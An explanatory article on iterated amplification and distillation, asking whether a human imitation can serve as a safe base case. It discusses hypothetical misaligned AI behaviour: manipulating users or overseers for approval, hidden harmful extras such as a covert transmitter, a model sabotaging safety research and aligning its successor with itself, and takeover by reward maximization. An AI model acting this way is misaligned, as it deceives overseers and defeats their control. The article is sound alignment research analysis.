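# Human imitation as the starting point of iterated amplification and distillation

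## What is iterated amplification, and why does its safety argument need a starting point?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to do or grade. In each round, a person gets help from many copies of an AI model, and a new model learns to reproduce what they produce together. That new model becomes the helper in the next round. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, developed the idea in the 2010s and published much of this material while working at OpenAI. People still argue over it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes it as a set of algorithms that "supposedly" leads to AI agents that do only what their supervisors would want.

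### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or grade

A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts these signals by source. A program can work out who won a game of Go. For labelling photographs or driving well, a person can show the system what to do or judge its attempts. Neither kind of signal works for designing a city's transit system, because no single person can take in enough of the problem to produce or recognise an excellent design, and data on how well a finished system works take about ten years to arrive. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) adds the example of managing every detail of a large computer network's security.

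The usual way around this is to train on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what people want. Christiano and his co-authors mention user satisfaction ratings as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes hard enough for high ratings may learn to manipulate users into giving them.

Imitation is the more cautious alternative. A model trained to do what a sensible person would do will behave roughly within the range of things people already do, but its ability will also stay roughly within the human range. Iterated amplification is an attempt to keep most of the safety of imitation while removing that limit on ability.

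### One turn of the cycle, and the next

Suppose a family has to choose between two flats and asks someone sensible for advice. This person, H, is the base human, whose judgment is the starting point for iterated amplification. H has one hour per question. Working alone, H skims the listings, guesses the heating bills and picks a flat.

The developers collect H's answers to many questions of all sizes and train the first model, A0, to give the same answers. If the training goes well, A0's answers are about as good as those H would give with an hour to work, but A0 answers in seconds and a thousand copies of it can run at once.

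Now H gets the question about the flats again, this time with help. H puts a sub-question to each of four copies of A0:

- What does each flat really cost per month, with heating and travel included?
- How long would everyone's daily journeys take?
- Is anything likely to be wrong with either building?
- What would this family come to regret about each place?

Each answer is as good as the one H would have given after a full hour on that sub-question alone. H reads all four and decides, which takes facts as well as value judgments, such as how many minutes on a bus a second bedroom is worth. This is **amplification**, which makes a stronger but slower agent by giving a human or a model more time and many calls to a weaker model. The combined system is usually written as Amplify(H, A0).

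Then comes **distillation**, which means training one fast model to reproduce the behaviour of the slower amplified system, by imitation or by reward. The result is A1, which gives straight away the kind of answer that H and four helpers reached together. In the next round H puts the sub-questions to A1. When A1 works out the monthly cost, its answer is as good as if H had split that question too, into rent, heating, travel and repairs, and consulted four helpers about it. A2 learns to copy the outcome, and so on:

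$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

On paper, the amount of human thought each model stands for grows quickly. If every copy is perfect and H always asks four sub-questions, A0 stands for one hour of H's thought, A1 for 1 + 4 = 5 hours, A2 for 1 + 4 × 5 = 21, and $A_n$ for $(4^{n+1}-1)/3$. A10 would stand for about 1.4 million hours. In practice, each round of copying loses something, and questions may not split so neatly. The scheme depends on the assumption, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, that a person can coordinate several copies of a model so that they do better than one copy. Even a small improvement is enough. If ten copies together beat a single copy by ten percent, the next model still has something to learn from.

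Training teaches A1 to reproduce the answers, but not the steps that led to them. A1 never has to split the question about the flats into four parts, and it may reach its answer quite differently from H. The 2018 paper counts this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece is often inefficient. It is also a safety concern, because H's approval of the original reasoning doesn't automatically extend to the reasoning A1 uses instead.

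The scheme also uses imitation to save H's time. Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to predict how H divides questions and combines answers, and H′ then does most of the amplifying. (Their experiments used toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of H.) Their main model starts out answering at random, whereas the description above starts with an already trained A0. But random helpers are useless, so at first the amplified system is effectively just H, and the model first learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. Both versions therefore start from an imitation of H.

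### The argument by induction

Why would anyone trust A10? Nobody can check its answers by repeating 1.4 million hours of work. Christiano's reply, in 2017, borrowed the form of a proof by induction. The property that he wanted to carry up the chain was being "benign", which his post *Corrigibility* (2017) explains as optimizing in accordance with our preferences. The argument goes like this:

1. H is benign.
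2. If an overseer is benign, the model trained under that overseer is benign as well.
3. If a model is benign, H working with many copies of it is benign as well.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that A0 is benign. Premise 3 then implies that Amplify(H, A0) is benign, and premise 2 implies that A1 is too. Repeating the last two steps shows that each later agent is also benign.

Premise 2 assumes two technologies that were not yet finished: a way to learn from the overseer what to reward, and robustness, a way to keep the model benign on inputs unlike those in its training. Premise 3 assumes a method of amplification that doesn't introduce new aims. Christiano called the argument plausible, said that nobody had formalized it, and warned that a small chance of failure might grow from round to round. A companion argument about ability says that amplification has to add more ability than distillation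 loses.

Premise 1 is the **base case**, the claim that the first agent in the chain has the safety property. Premises 2 and 3 together form the **inductive step**, the claim that if one model in the chain has the property, the next one will too. Most of the technical difficulty seems to be in the inductive step, so the base case is easy to take for granted.

An inductive step doesn't prove a claim without a starting case. Suppose someone claims that every whole number equals the next one. If n = n + 1, then adding one to both sides gives n + 1 = n + 2, so if the claim held for one number, it would hold for the next. This step is valid, but the claim is false for every number, so the step has no true case to start from.

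Something similar can happen with the flats. Suppose A0 copies H well in general but has a slight bias towards one letting agency and understates the faults of its buildings. H puts the four sub-questions to four copies of A0, and all the answers favour that agency. H weighs them honestly and recommends the agency's flat, and A1 learns with perfect accuracy to recommend it too. Neither H nor the distillation was at fault, and the inductive step still holds, because it covers only models whose predecessor was already sound. Asking forty copies would not have helped, because this is a **shared error**, a mistake that all copies of a model make on the same input.

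H takes part in every round and can catch some of the helpers' errors, such as a reported monthly rent of four pounds. But the scheme is meant for questions that H cannot judge unaided, and with each round, more of what H knows about the problem comes through the helpers.

The requirements on the base case depend on which safety property the argument carries forward. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI **aligned** with its operator H if it is trying to do what H wants. An aligned AI can still make honest mistakes. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes apples is aligned, even if H would rather have had oranges. In the story above, the lean towards the letting agency could be a failure of alignment or an error about buildings, and the bad advice looks the same in both cases.

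An agent is **corrigible** if it is disposed to keep its operators informed and able to correct it, and to help them correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano writes that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along, instead of benignness. He argues that the first model only needs to be close enough to corrigible, because an agent with a slightly wrong picture of what H wants can still know that H would like the picture fixed. Such an agent helps to fix it, and prefers to build successors that share H's preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, since a small stumble leaves you on the path.

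*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this. It predicts that repeated testing and correction will quickly fix the problems people can detect but miss the important ones. That worry applies fairly strongly to A0, because its undetected faults would be built into everything trained after it. Even on Christiano's more hopeful view, the argument still needs a base case, though a wider range of starting points would work.

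### AlphaGo Zero, and what it has that this scheme lacks

A similar cycle worked in AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. DeepMind described the program on 18 October 2017, and a day later Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) called it a proof of concept for his own strategy.

Given a board position, AlphaGo Zero's single neural network produces a set of probabilities over possible moves, p, and a forecast of who will win, v (DeepMind, 2017). To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p and v to guide which continuations it explores. The search is slow, but it picks better moves than p would alone. Training then adjusts p to predict the search's choices. A better p improves the search, which provides new targets for training p. The search is the amplification, the training is the distillation, and p has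 the role of A.

The resemblance breaks down at the starting point. AlphaZero, the version of the program that also plays chess and shogi, began with random play and no knowledge beyond the rules, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. Its first player was as bad as a player can be, and this did no lasting harm. The quantity that its training minimizes helps to explain why:

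$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game under the rules (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and π is the set of move probabilities from the search. The first term pulls the forecast v towards the actual result, which the rules decide however wrong the forecast is. The middle term is distillation, which pulls p towards π. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Iterated amplification has roughly the middle term, but nothing that corresponds to z.

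In the discussion below *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one commenter points out that somebody eventually wins the game, which stops p from drifting completely away from reality. A respondent agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Another commenter asks whether iterated amplification is also grounded, since H answers the questions at the bottom of the tree without help. The reply is that it is grounded while the developers are gathering data from H, but loses that outside contact once models simulate the process. A simulated game of Go, by contrast, has a winner even if both players move at random.

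According to OpenAI, AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. It builds that signal from H's answers to small questions and H's way of combining answers. Christiano and colleagues state that there is no external measure of a good answer, and that the goal is only implicit in how H coordinates copies of the model. Losing games corrects a Go program that starts with bad strategies, but a chain of models that starts with a skewed version of H's judgment can be checked only against that judgment and whatever H can still notice. For the same reason, Christiano says that letting a policy think longer may make it both smarter and more aligned, provided that it was close enough to aligned to begin with.

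Much therefore depends on how well A0 copies H. **Imitation fidelity** is how close the model's distribution of outputs is to the human's, under a stated measure and on stated inputs. The inputs need stating because amplification changes them. H may have answered thousands of ordinary questions for the training set but never the kind of narrow sub-question that arises three levels down, such as one about the resale value of a boiler. The 2018 paper makes the designer responsible for ensuring that the training questions cover every sub-question that might come up. A sub-question they don't cover is an **off-distribution input**, one unlike those on which A0 was trained to match the human, and A0's score on familiar questions is weak evidence of how it will respond. Even a model with high fidelity may have a **hidden capability**, something it can do that the imitated human cannot, and that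 its ordinary imitative output does not show.

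## Which agent is the base case, and what must be true of it?

In theory the induction starts with a person, but in practice the first agent that developers copy, run many times and build on is a model. Discussions of the scheme often switch between the two. At least five different agents could be the starting point: H in person, an exact copy of H, the trained model A0, a language model trained on human writing in general, and an assistant that people already use. Most reasons for trusting one of these agents don't apply to the others.

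### The person and the copy

H must be capable as well as decent. Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, assumes that some human experts exceed a threshold of general ability. Given unlimited time and memory, and assistants about as intelligent as themselves, these experts could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. If H is below the threshold, the chain may stop improving, however faithful the copies are.

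H must also try to help the user and keep the user in control, and many people would rather pursue their own values. Wei Dai, who took part in many of these debates, pointed out that the scheme wouldn't work with a religious fanatic as H. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who wrote several critiques of the scheme, described a subtler failure. Suppose H means well but doesn't trust whoever will play the part of H in later rounds. H might ask the helpers for wording that will push those later decisions in the direction H thinks is right. Distillation would then produce a model that is good at manipulating people, even though H was neither selfish nor cruel and may have seen the manipulation as a duty.

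One commenter said that H is really A−1, H's parents are A−2, and the induction has no valid start. It's true that nobody proves anything about H. People trust H because H has behaved well for years, in ordinary situations and with the powers of one person.

An exact copy of H would respond to every input as H would, so it would share H's safety properties, though those may not be good enough for the job. The exact copy is useful as an ideal, but developers couldn't build one and verify that it was exact, because no finite set of comparisons can show that it would match H on every question, including those H has never faced.

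In Cotra's description, A0 carries out all the tasks of a personal assistant as H would, though she adds that this requires much more powerful imitation learning than existed when she wrote. Even with such imitation learning, A0 will share H's good character only if the training adds no misaligned optimization and loses no important part of what H values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the scheme, has pressed Christiano on the X-and-only-X problem, which is roughly how to train a system to do X and nothing else. Replying to Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano accepted that the difficulties it raised were legitimate, but added that problems like X-and-only-X also affect other approaches to alignment.

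H's record is weak evidence about A0 because A0 matches H's mind only in its answers, and only on questions like those in its training. Christiano told Armstrong that a supervised learner is basically trying to do what he wants on its training distribution, but may "generalize catastrophically to unseen situations". A0 also runs faster than H and in many copies, and nobody has observed H behaving well as a thousand copies working at high speed.

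A comment below Cotra's post replaces the useless random helpers of the first round with rocks. If H always has two helpers, the first trained model imitates one person with two rocks, the next imitates 1 + 2 = 3 people, the one after that 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, and after n rounds the model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. The rocks don't need any safety property, because H gets nothing from them, so only H and the copying have to be trusted. The commenter thinks the scheme is safe when each model imitates the amplified system, but unsafe when each model tries to maximize a reward that the amplified system assigns.

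### Models that nobody trained to copy H

Developers in 2026 can start from a language model pretrained on human text, which already imitates a huge range of writers and characters, including liars and fictional villains. To use it as the base, they would have to show that a prompt or further training reliably makes it act as a character as trustworthy as H, and that it stays in that character through thousands of odd sub-questions.

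People disagree about how hard this is. In a 2025 online exchange about alignment, one participant warned that users would immediately ask a very capable predictor what an intelligent agent would do to reach some goal, and then act on the answer. Another replied that no superintelligent agent wrote any of the training text, so the model would produce something like a science fiction story about one. On that view, the bad characters in a pretrained model are human-level, and people can catch them. An Anthropic researcher in the same exchange was less sure, because training a model to be much more capable also changes which characters it is likely to produce, and bad characters are more dangerous when they are capable.

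One participant in the same exchange argued that an aligned model N can help align model N + 1, which is less intelligent than N for most of its training, so developers can set its values early and keep them in place. The participant compared this to induction and said "we know the base case works because we have Opus 3", meaning Claude 3 Opus, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2024.

Because an assistant like this was trained further after pretraining and isn't a copy of any particular H, trust in it has to come from how it behaves. The Anthropic researcher agreed that current models behave well and called the bootstrapping plan the main hope. But he also said that the company still relied extensively on people to find alignment problems, and he worried about a model that sabotages safety research. Such a model wouldn't need the power to take over anything itself if it could align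 its successor with itself instead of with people, because it could leave the takeover to the successor. So before Opus 3 could serve as a base case, someone would have to show that it's a sound judge of models more capable than itself, in addition to behaving well in conversation.

### Strengthening the human first

Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski, who work on the mathematical theory of agents, suggested a different order in 2025, in which developers make the human stronger first and then copy the result. They call the plan adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, and one round of it goes like this:

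1. A person takes the role of principal, and this person's values are the standard for everything that follows.
2. Developers build an adviser slightly smarter than the principal.
3. The principal consults the adviser under a protocol, a set of rules for which advice to ask for and when to act on it. The rules are meant to guarantee that the advice does no harm in expectation, as judged by the principal's own values.
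4. Developers train the adviser to give advice that the principal can use under these rules.
5. They record what the principal and adviser do as a pair, and train a successor to imitate the pair.
6. The successor becomes the principal of the next round.

Most of the mathematics for the protocol doesn't exist yet, but Wyeth gives a toy example of the reasoning he has in mind. The principal can take $6 or accept a gamble that picks one of ten numbers at random and pays $10 if a hidden binary digit attached to that number is 1. The principal can't work out the digits but can check an answer when the adviser supplies one. With no advice, the gamble is worth $5, so the principal should refuse it. If the adviser demonstrates that seven of the digits are 1, the gamble is worth at least $7 and the principal should accept.

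If the adviser reveals only five 1s, the principal should refuse. The adviser may have worked out all ten digits and kept quiet about five zeros, in which case the gamble is worth 5 dollars. But suppose the principal has good reason to believe that the other five digits are too hard even for the adviser. Then the adviser can't have chosen to hide the bad ones, and each is still an even chance:

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 7.5$$

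Now the principal should accept. The same five answers are safe to act on in one case but not the other because of a difference in what the adviser can compute. Wyeth has since come to doubt the plan as it stands, because it is very hard to limit what a language model can compute.

Because the first model now copies a pair, the advice must not corrupt H's values, and H must follow the protocol without lapses. Wyeth wants H to be unusually steady and careful, and he puts the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25 percent even if everyone does everything right.

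The pair's successor must also be able to learn. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that imitation captures a snapshot of a person and misses how a person figures something out over weeks and months. He compared it to training AlphaZero up to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then showing another model every stage of that progress. He was very confident that the second model couldn't carry on improving to 3500 without further training. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too. He expects developers to solve this before any AI system becomes dangerous, since the dangerous systems will also need to cope with new situations. Byrnes answered that other training methods might produce this ability, but imitation never does. If he is right, a copy of H could be perfectly trustworthy and still be a poor foundation,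 because it would lack one of the abilities that made H worth copying.

### Nice because it is weak

Suppose that one of these candidates does behave well. Armstrong thinks that good behaviour is the wrong thing to try to carry up the chain. He and Christiano discussed this in 2018, using a simplified picture in which H checks A0, A0 checks A1, and so on. His objection has four steps:

1. $A_n$ is nice, in the sense that it behaves sensibly when it acts on its own.
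2. It may be nice only because it lacks power, can't do certain things or hasn't thought of certain plans.
3. $A_{n+1}$ is more capable, so some of those limits may no longer hold.
4. So the niceness of $A_n$ doesn't imply that $A_{n+1}$ is nice, even if both have the same aims.

The second step does most of the work. In an earlier critique, Armstrong argued that nearly all alignment is conditional in this way. A spam filter is safe as long as it can't influence which messages people send. He wrote $T_n$ for the tasks that $A_n$ will attempt and $P_n$ for the set of policies it can choose from. He was willing to grant that some procedure could guarantee the following:

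$$A_n \text{ aligned on } (T_n, P_n) \;\Rightarrow\; A_{n+1} \text{ aligned on } (T_n, P_n)$$

But the scheme needs $A_{n+1}$ to be aligned on $(T_{n+1}, P_{n+1})$, where it does more and has more options. Armstrong considers this a much harder question that no check on the old tasks will settle.

A commenter gave the example of an AI that is misaligned only in how much energy it uses. It starts at 1 watt and uses ten times as much after each round of improvement. After ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts, which is clearly a problem, and after nineteen it uses 10 billion gigawatts, far more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The first model already had the flaw, but no test of its behaviour would have given anyone a reason to worry.

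Armstrong's example, from a critique of an earlier version of the scheme, is about a reward function r that agrees perfectly with human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few strange ones people have thought of. Suppose r measures how content people report feeling. A human trains the first model, A1 in his numbering, on a reward meant to match r. This model has little speed or time, so it can only affect ordinary life, where the way to make people report contentment is to make them happy. Developers then turn A1 into a slower and more powerful overseer, which works out the reward for A2, and they repeat the process with later models. Armstrong says that if nobody looks for exotic test cases, the rewards will at best get closer and closer to r.

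Eventually some $A_n$ is powerful enough to take over, and its overseer, which has the same objective, approves. $A_n$ then moves the world into circumstances that nobody considered, perhaps ones in which people report bliss because a drug leaves them unable to report anything else, and it maximizes $r$ there. Every model in the chain has passed every test its overseer set, and no goals have drifted. One could say that things went wrong at $A_n$, where the harm happened, at $A_1$, which had the same faulty reward, or even with the human who supplied that reward. Armstrong's own diagnosis is that the increase in capacity put the system out of alignment.

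Christiano disagreed about the source of the failure. He argued that if people can see that maximizing r would go against their interests, for example by taking away their control over the situation, then an overseer that chooses r for its successor has already failed to try to do what they want. By "aligned" he meant trying to do this on every input, not just everyday ones. Another commenter objected that amplified overseers are supposed to notice more consequences than a human can, so there's no reason for the rewards to settle at r. The commenter added that each model in that version of the scheme maximizes only its next reward and has no long-term plans except those contained in its overseer's judgments, so it should be fairly incompetent where its overseer is.

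Armstrong and Christiano came closest to a shared crux when Armstrong said that catastrophic generalization to unseen situations probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano replied that this could happen even with the correct reward, and that it is part of the general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers can work on separately. Armstrong didn't think the two problems separate so cleanly. On either view, choosing a base case requires knowing how A0 will act on inputs that its training didn't cover and with powers that it doesn't yet have.

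### What kind of property can go up the chain?

By the end of the 2018 discussion, Christiano confirmed that by "aligned" he meant something stronger than nice. An aligned agent takes no unaligned actions. It also assesses a more capable agent's decisions in a way that preserves alignment, preserves the property of preserving alignment, and so on. In the simplified picture, an A0 with this property will approve A1 only if A1 also has it, and A1 will apply the same standard to A2.

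Armstrong accepted that this property "does induct properly", but he found it far less intuitive. The property moves most of the difficulty into the base case. H now has to make sure that A0 is well behaved, that A0 will judge a more powerful model correctly, and that the model it approves will do the same for the next. H's ordinary work contains very little evidence about any of this. For example, a training set of sensible advice about flats may include no case where H had to decide whether a mind more capable than H's own was safe to put in charge.

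Armstrong went on to predict what would happen with any proposed property C of this kind. He expected one of four outcomes:

- C doesn't carry from one model to the next.
- C carries upward, but only because it already contains a complete account of what humans want. The induction works and achieves nothing.
- C carries upward and does some work, but it's too narrow to make a powerful agent safe.
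- C carries upward and the result is safe, but the chain needs only one or two steps.

He thought the first three were more likely, but he presented this as intuition that further research might correct. When a commenter asked what the last outcome would look like, he described building a few levels of higher intelligence under tight constraints, only to solve specific remaining problems.

Another commenter agreed with Armstrong's list only if every model in the chain maximizes some simple measure of value. In that case, either the measure is already right and the induction is pointless, or it's wrong and the outcome is bad. But an early model could instead want to help people, recognize that it doesn't yet know how, and so ask them questions and defer to their answers. It might need many rounds to understand human values well enough to act on its own understanding, and deference would keep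 it safe in the meantime. The induction would then be useful over many steps, a possibility the list doesn't include.

A third commenter doubted that $A_n$ would be capable enough to assess $A_{n+1}$ at all. Smaller steps would make the assessment easier, but more of them would be needed, and C could be lost at any one. If C has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 steps and about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000.

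Whatever C is, people also need a way to tell whether a model has it, which is difficult for a reason Armstrong gave in an earlier critique. If H keeps rejecting models that look corrupted, the process selects for models that look uncorrupted. Some of these will be honest, but looking perfect may be easier for a corrupted model than for an honest one.

Christiano favours deference, or corrigibility, partly because he expects a model that has most of this property to want the rest. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) argues that, outside a few simple examples, a strong form of it can't avoid the problem of working out what humans value, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. An example from Armstrong's earlier critique suggests why. Suppose an AI is driving someone to an important meeting and a pigeon is in the road. Whether the AI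 may run over the pigeon depends on whether it is a common city pigeon or the last male of its species, so the AI needs to know a good deal about what matters before it can tell that there is something to ask about. Even if it asks and sincerely defers to H's decision, it may already have made that decision for H, because a person deciding something enormous has to rely on summaries, and a model can push that person towards almost any decision by choosing which true things to mention.

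Christiano doesn't think a model needs a full account of someone's values to try to help them. He told Armstrong that he didn't know what Armstrong really wanted even in mundane circumstances, but could still try his best to help him get it, and that this would be enough to avert catastrophe even if Armstrong were an alien. Yudkowsky questions whether this attitude, corrigibility, has a simple core that scales, and whether people could find that core by searching for ways of thinking that seem corrigible over a fairly short range of abilities. A0 would give them only a short range to examine. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, Christiano agreed that if there is a useful concept of corrigibility, nobody has defined it precisely yet, and that he knew of no training method he believed would ensure it.

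## Would an exact imitation of a human be as safe as the human?

An exact copy of a corrigible person would be corrigible too, without anyone having to define corrigibility first. Yudkowsky doubts most of Christiano's scheme, but in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* he writes that an exact imitation of a human "possesses exactly the same alignment properties as the human", and calls this the idea in the scheme that interests him most. He would be fairly comfortable giving Christiano the keys to the universe because he expects that Christiano would eventually hand them back, and an exact copy of Christiano would do the same.

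Yudkowsky doesn't have the same trust in a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to win Christiano's approval, because of the X-and-only-X problem.

### X and only X

Suppose developers train an AI system to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each program on thousands of scrambled cubes and score it higher for solving more of them in fewer moves. Yudkowsky imagines a program that does this well but also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. It scores as high as a program that only solves cubes. The test measures X, solving cubes, but the developers want a program optimized for X and only X. To test for that, they would have to rule out every harmful extra behavior, including those they haven't thought of.

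H's approval has the same weakness as a reward. If a model learns to write advice about flats that H approves of, X is "H approves". Advice that steers the family towards one landlord will score as well as honest advice if H doesn't notice the steering. If the steering also makes the advice sound more confident, the advice may score better.

Yudkowsky thinks this gives careless developers a head start, because they can plug in a test for X and begin training while careful developers are still working on new basic problems. He finds it very plausible that such difficulties add up to an extra two years of work.

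An exact imitation avoids the problem because nobody has to recognise the harmful extras. Write $p_H(y \mid x)$ for the probability that H gives output y to input x, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the copy's probability. If these are equal for every x and y, then for any set B of outputs,

$$q(B \mid x) = p_H(B \mid x)$$

B could be the set of all programs with a hidden transmitter. If H would never write such a program, neither would the copy, even if no inspector could find the transmitter.

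Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he considers it implausible and doesn't rely on it. He plans to have a smarter overseer inspect a weaker model's workings and notice when an action serves a hidden purpose. He would also look for situations where a model is most likely to do harm, or for evidence that it won't. He calls both tasks hard, and says that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

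### Why an imitator might not take over the world

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind have a more general argument for trusting imitators, which doesn't need the copy to be exact. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reason roughly as follows:

1. An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
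2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans with that much control would accept human extinction.
4. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very bad imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
5. So an advanced imitator is very unlikely to do this.

A model could get many details of H's behaviour wrong without making a mistake as glaring as conquering the world. Cohen and Hutter add that training pushes an imitator towards a safe target, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to justify every step leading to it. Most of their paper rebuts six such predictions, including several in which some part of the model takes control of its behaviour.

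Cohen and Hutter also explain why imitators differ from reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner may understand perfectly well what we want but still choose whatever brings the most reward. So it isn't much comfort that, as people sometimes say, an AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what we want. An imitator chooses what a human would do, so the better it understands humans, the more human its choices should be. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict highly competent long-term planners without imposing the same burdens on imitators.

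The conclusion that an imitation of a human wouldn't wipe out humanity is narrower than the one iterated amplification needs. An excellent imitation of a swindler would pass that test, since swindlers don't wipe out humanity. The first model in the chain also has to be honest about everyday matters, such as boilers and letting agencies.

Their argument fits A0 fairly well but weakens further up the chain. A1 imitates H working with four helpers, and A10 imitates a tree of work equivalent to about 1.4 million hours. A10 could imitate that tree perfectly and still be easy to tell apart from any human. So the fact that no human has taken over the world is weak evidence that A10 would be safe.

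Developers could stop at A0, where the argument is strongest, but the model would have only roughly human ability. Because of this limit, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) instead favors predicting what humans would do under chosen conditions.

The argument also doesn't cover a chain that distils by reward, because the resulting models are reinforcement learners. A common precaution is to penalise such a model for moving too far from a trusted imitator, as measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, say this is done with all leading language models. They argue that it can't reliably control an advanced agent when the trusted model is itself only a learned predictor. Developers could therefore start with a safe A0 and lose the safety that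 imitation provides as soon as they train A1 on rewards.

### A million copies with a day each

An exact copy of H acts as H would in the copy's situation, but H has never been in most of the situations that arise inside a chain.

One difference is that the copies do far more work than H. Suppose H is careful, but once in every 10,000 hours makes a seriously bad decision out of tiredness or temper. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about eight bad decisions in a forty-year career, and colleagues might catch most of them. Exact copies make bad decisions at the same rate, so a tree containing 1.4 million hours of work has about 140. A bad decision deep in the tree may only spoil an estimate of a heating bill, but one near the top could decide which flat the family takes.

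In the version of the scheme that Yudkowsky criticises, each copy also works for at most a day, because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. This limit affects safety as well as ability, because someone who has made a bad decision may reconsider it the next morning or after talking to a friend. H's good record over many years is partly due to such second thoughts, and a copy that stops in the evening doesn't have time for them.

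Copies could leave notes for one another. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* considers humans who keep inventing things by taking notes obsessively. The commenter argues that if this worked, the result would pursue goals but wouldn't be ruthless, because humans have social instincts. That seems reasonable as long as each reader understands what the notes are for.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that imitations of safe people won't form a safe system when combined. Christiano once described to him a system of people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another by phone number, none of whom sees everything the system is doing. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces good Chinese answers by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The room can order dinner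 in Chinese without the person inside choosing the food. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, thousands of decent people could carry out a plan that none of them would approve of if they understood it.

Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing the full table of second derivatives. Suppose each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He doesn't see how any number of them could invent this method, unless they were running some cleverer program they didn't understand. They also couldn't tell whether that program was using the method for good or evil. Making the copies more exact wouldn't help, because the original person would have the same limits.

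Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, which amplification has to avoid introducing. He agreed that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimization, and that amplification fails if they do. But he thinks that even people who each have only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought much of the disagreement was about whether hard thinking can be broken into small pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

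Some inputs may also be designed to mislead. If a system much smarter than the copies learns to get high approval scores from them, Yudkowsky expects it to manipulate them, because humans "are not secure systems". Christiano again answers that amplification must not create such a system. If one did arise, exact copies might be easier to manipulate than H. A con artist gets only a few attempts before H becomes suspicious, but a program could try a million messages, each on a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier attempts.

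### What would a person do with total control?

No human has ever controlled all of humanity, but one reader who agreed with the conclusion of Cohen and Hutter's paper objected in an online discussion that this may only be because no human has been able to. If people have lacked the ability, history doesn't show what they would do with it. The reader thinks imitators are probably safe because they won't become enormously powerful, and points out that limiting an AI's power would make almost any design safe.

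Cohen and Hutter rely on this kind of weakness themselves when they discuss a model given the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI taking over the world. They say that the model will continue the story as a human author would, and that no human author can write a plan that would work. This is a good answer for an imitation of one author, but it's less reassuring for A10, which developers build so that it can write plans no single human could.

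Another participant defended the paper by arguing that most people don't want that much power. Someone who receives $10 million will probably invest it sensibly instead of taking big risks to reach $10 trillion. People tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would classify a sudden rise as unlike human behaviour. People also enjoy power partly because others praise them, so very few would want everyone else dead. The first reader wasn't persuaded, though both were guessing. If people could keep and spend $10 trillion taken without broad consent, this reader would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent wanted it, and very surprised if fewer than 1 percent did.

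Suppose 10 percent of people would seize total control if they could. A model that imitated a different random person on each of 100 occasions would almost certainly imitate at least one person who would seize control. If it imitated the same random person every time, there would be a 90 percent chance that no copy would seize control and a 10 percent chance that every copy would. Choosing H, the person to imitate, carefully could therefore remove most of the danger, if anyone knew how to identify someone who would not seize control.

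H's behavior in ordinary life may not show how H would act with much more power. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes a pessimistic remark that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and that this friendliness often breaks down when they gain a lot of power. If this is true of H, a faithful copy would become unfriendly as it grew more powerful, even if nobody manipulated it and it never improved itself. Armstrong's worry about models that are nice because they are weak would then also apply to the human being imitated.

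### Human safety problems

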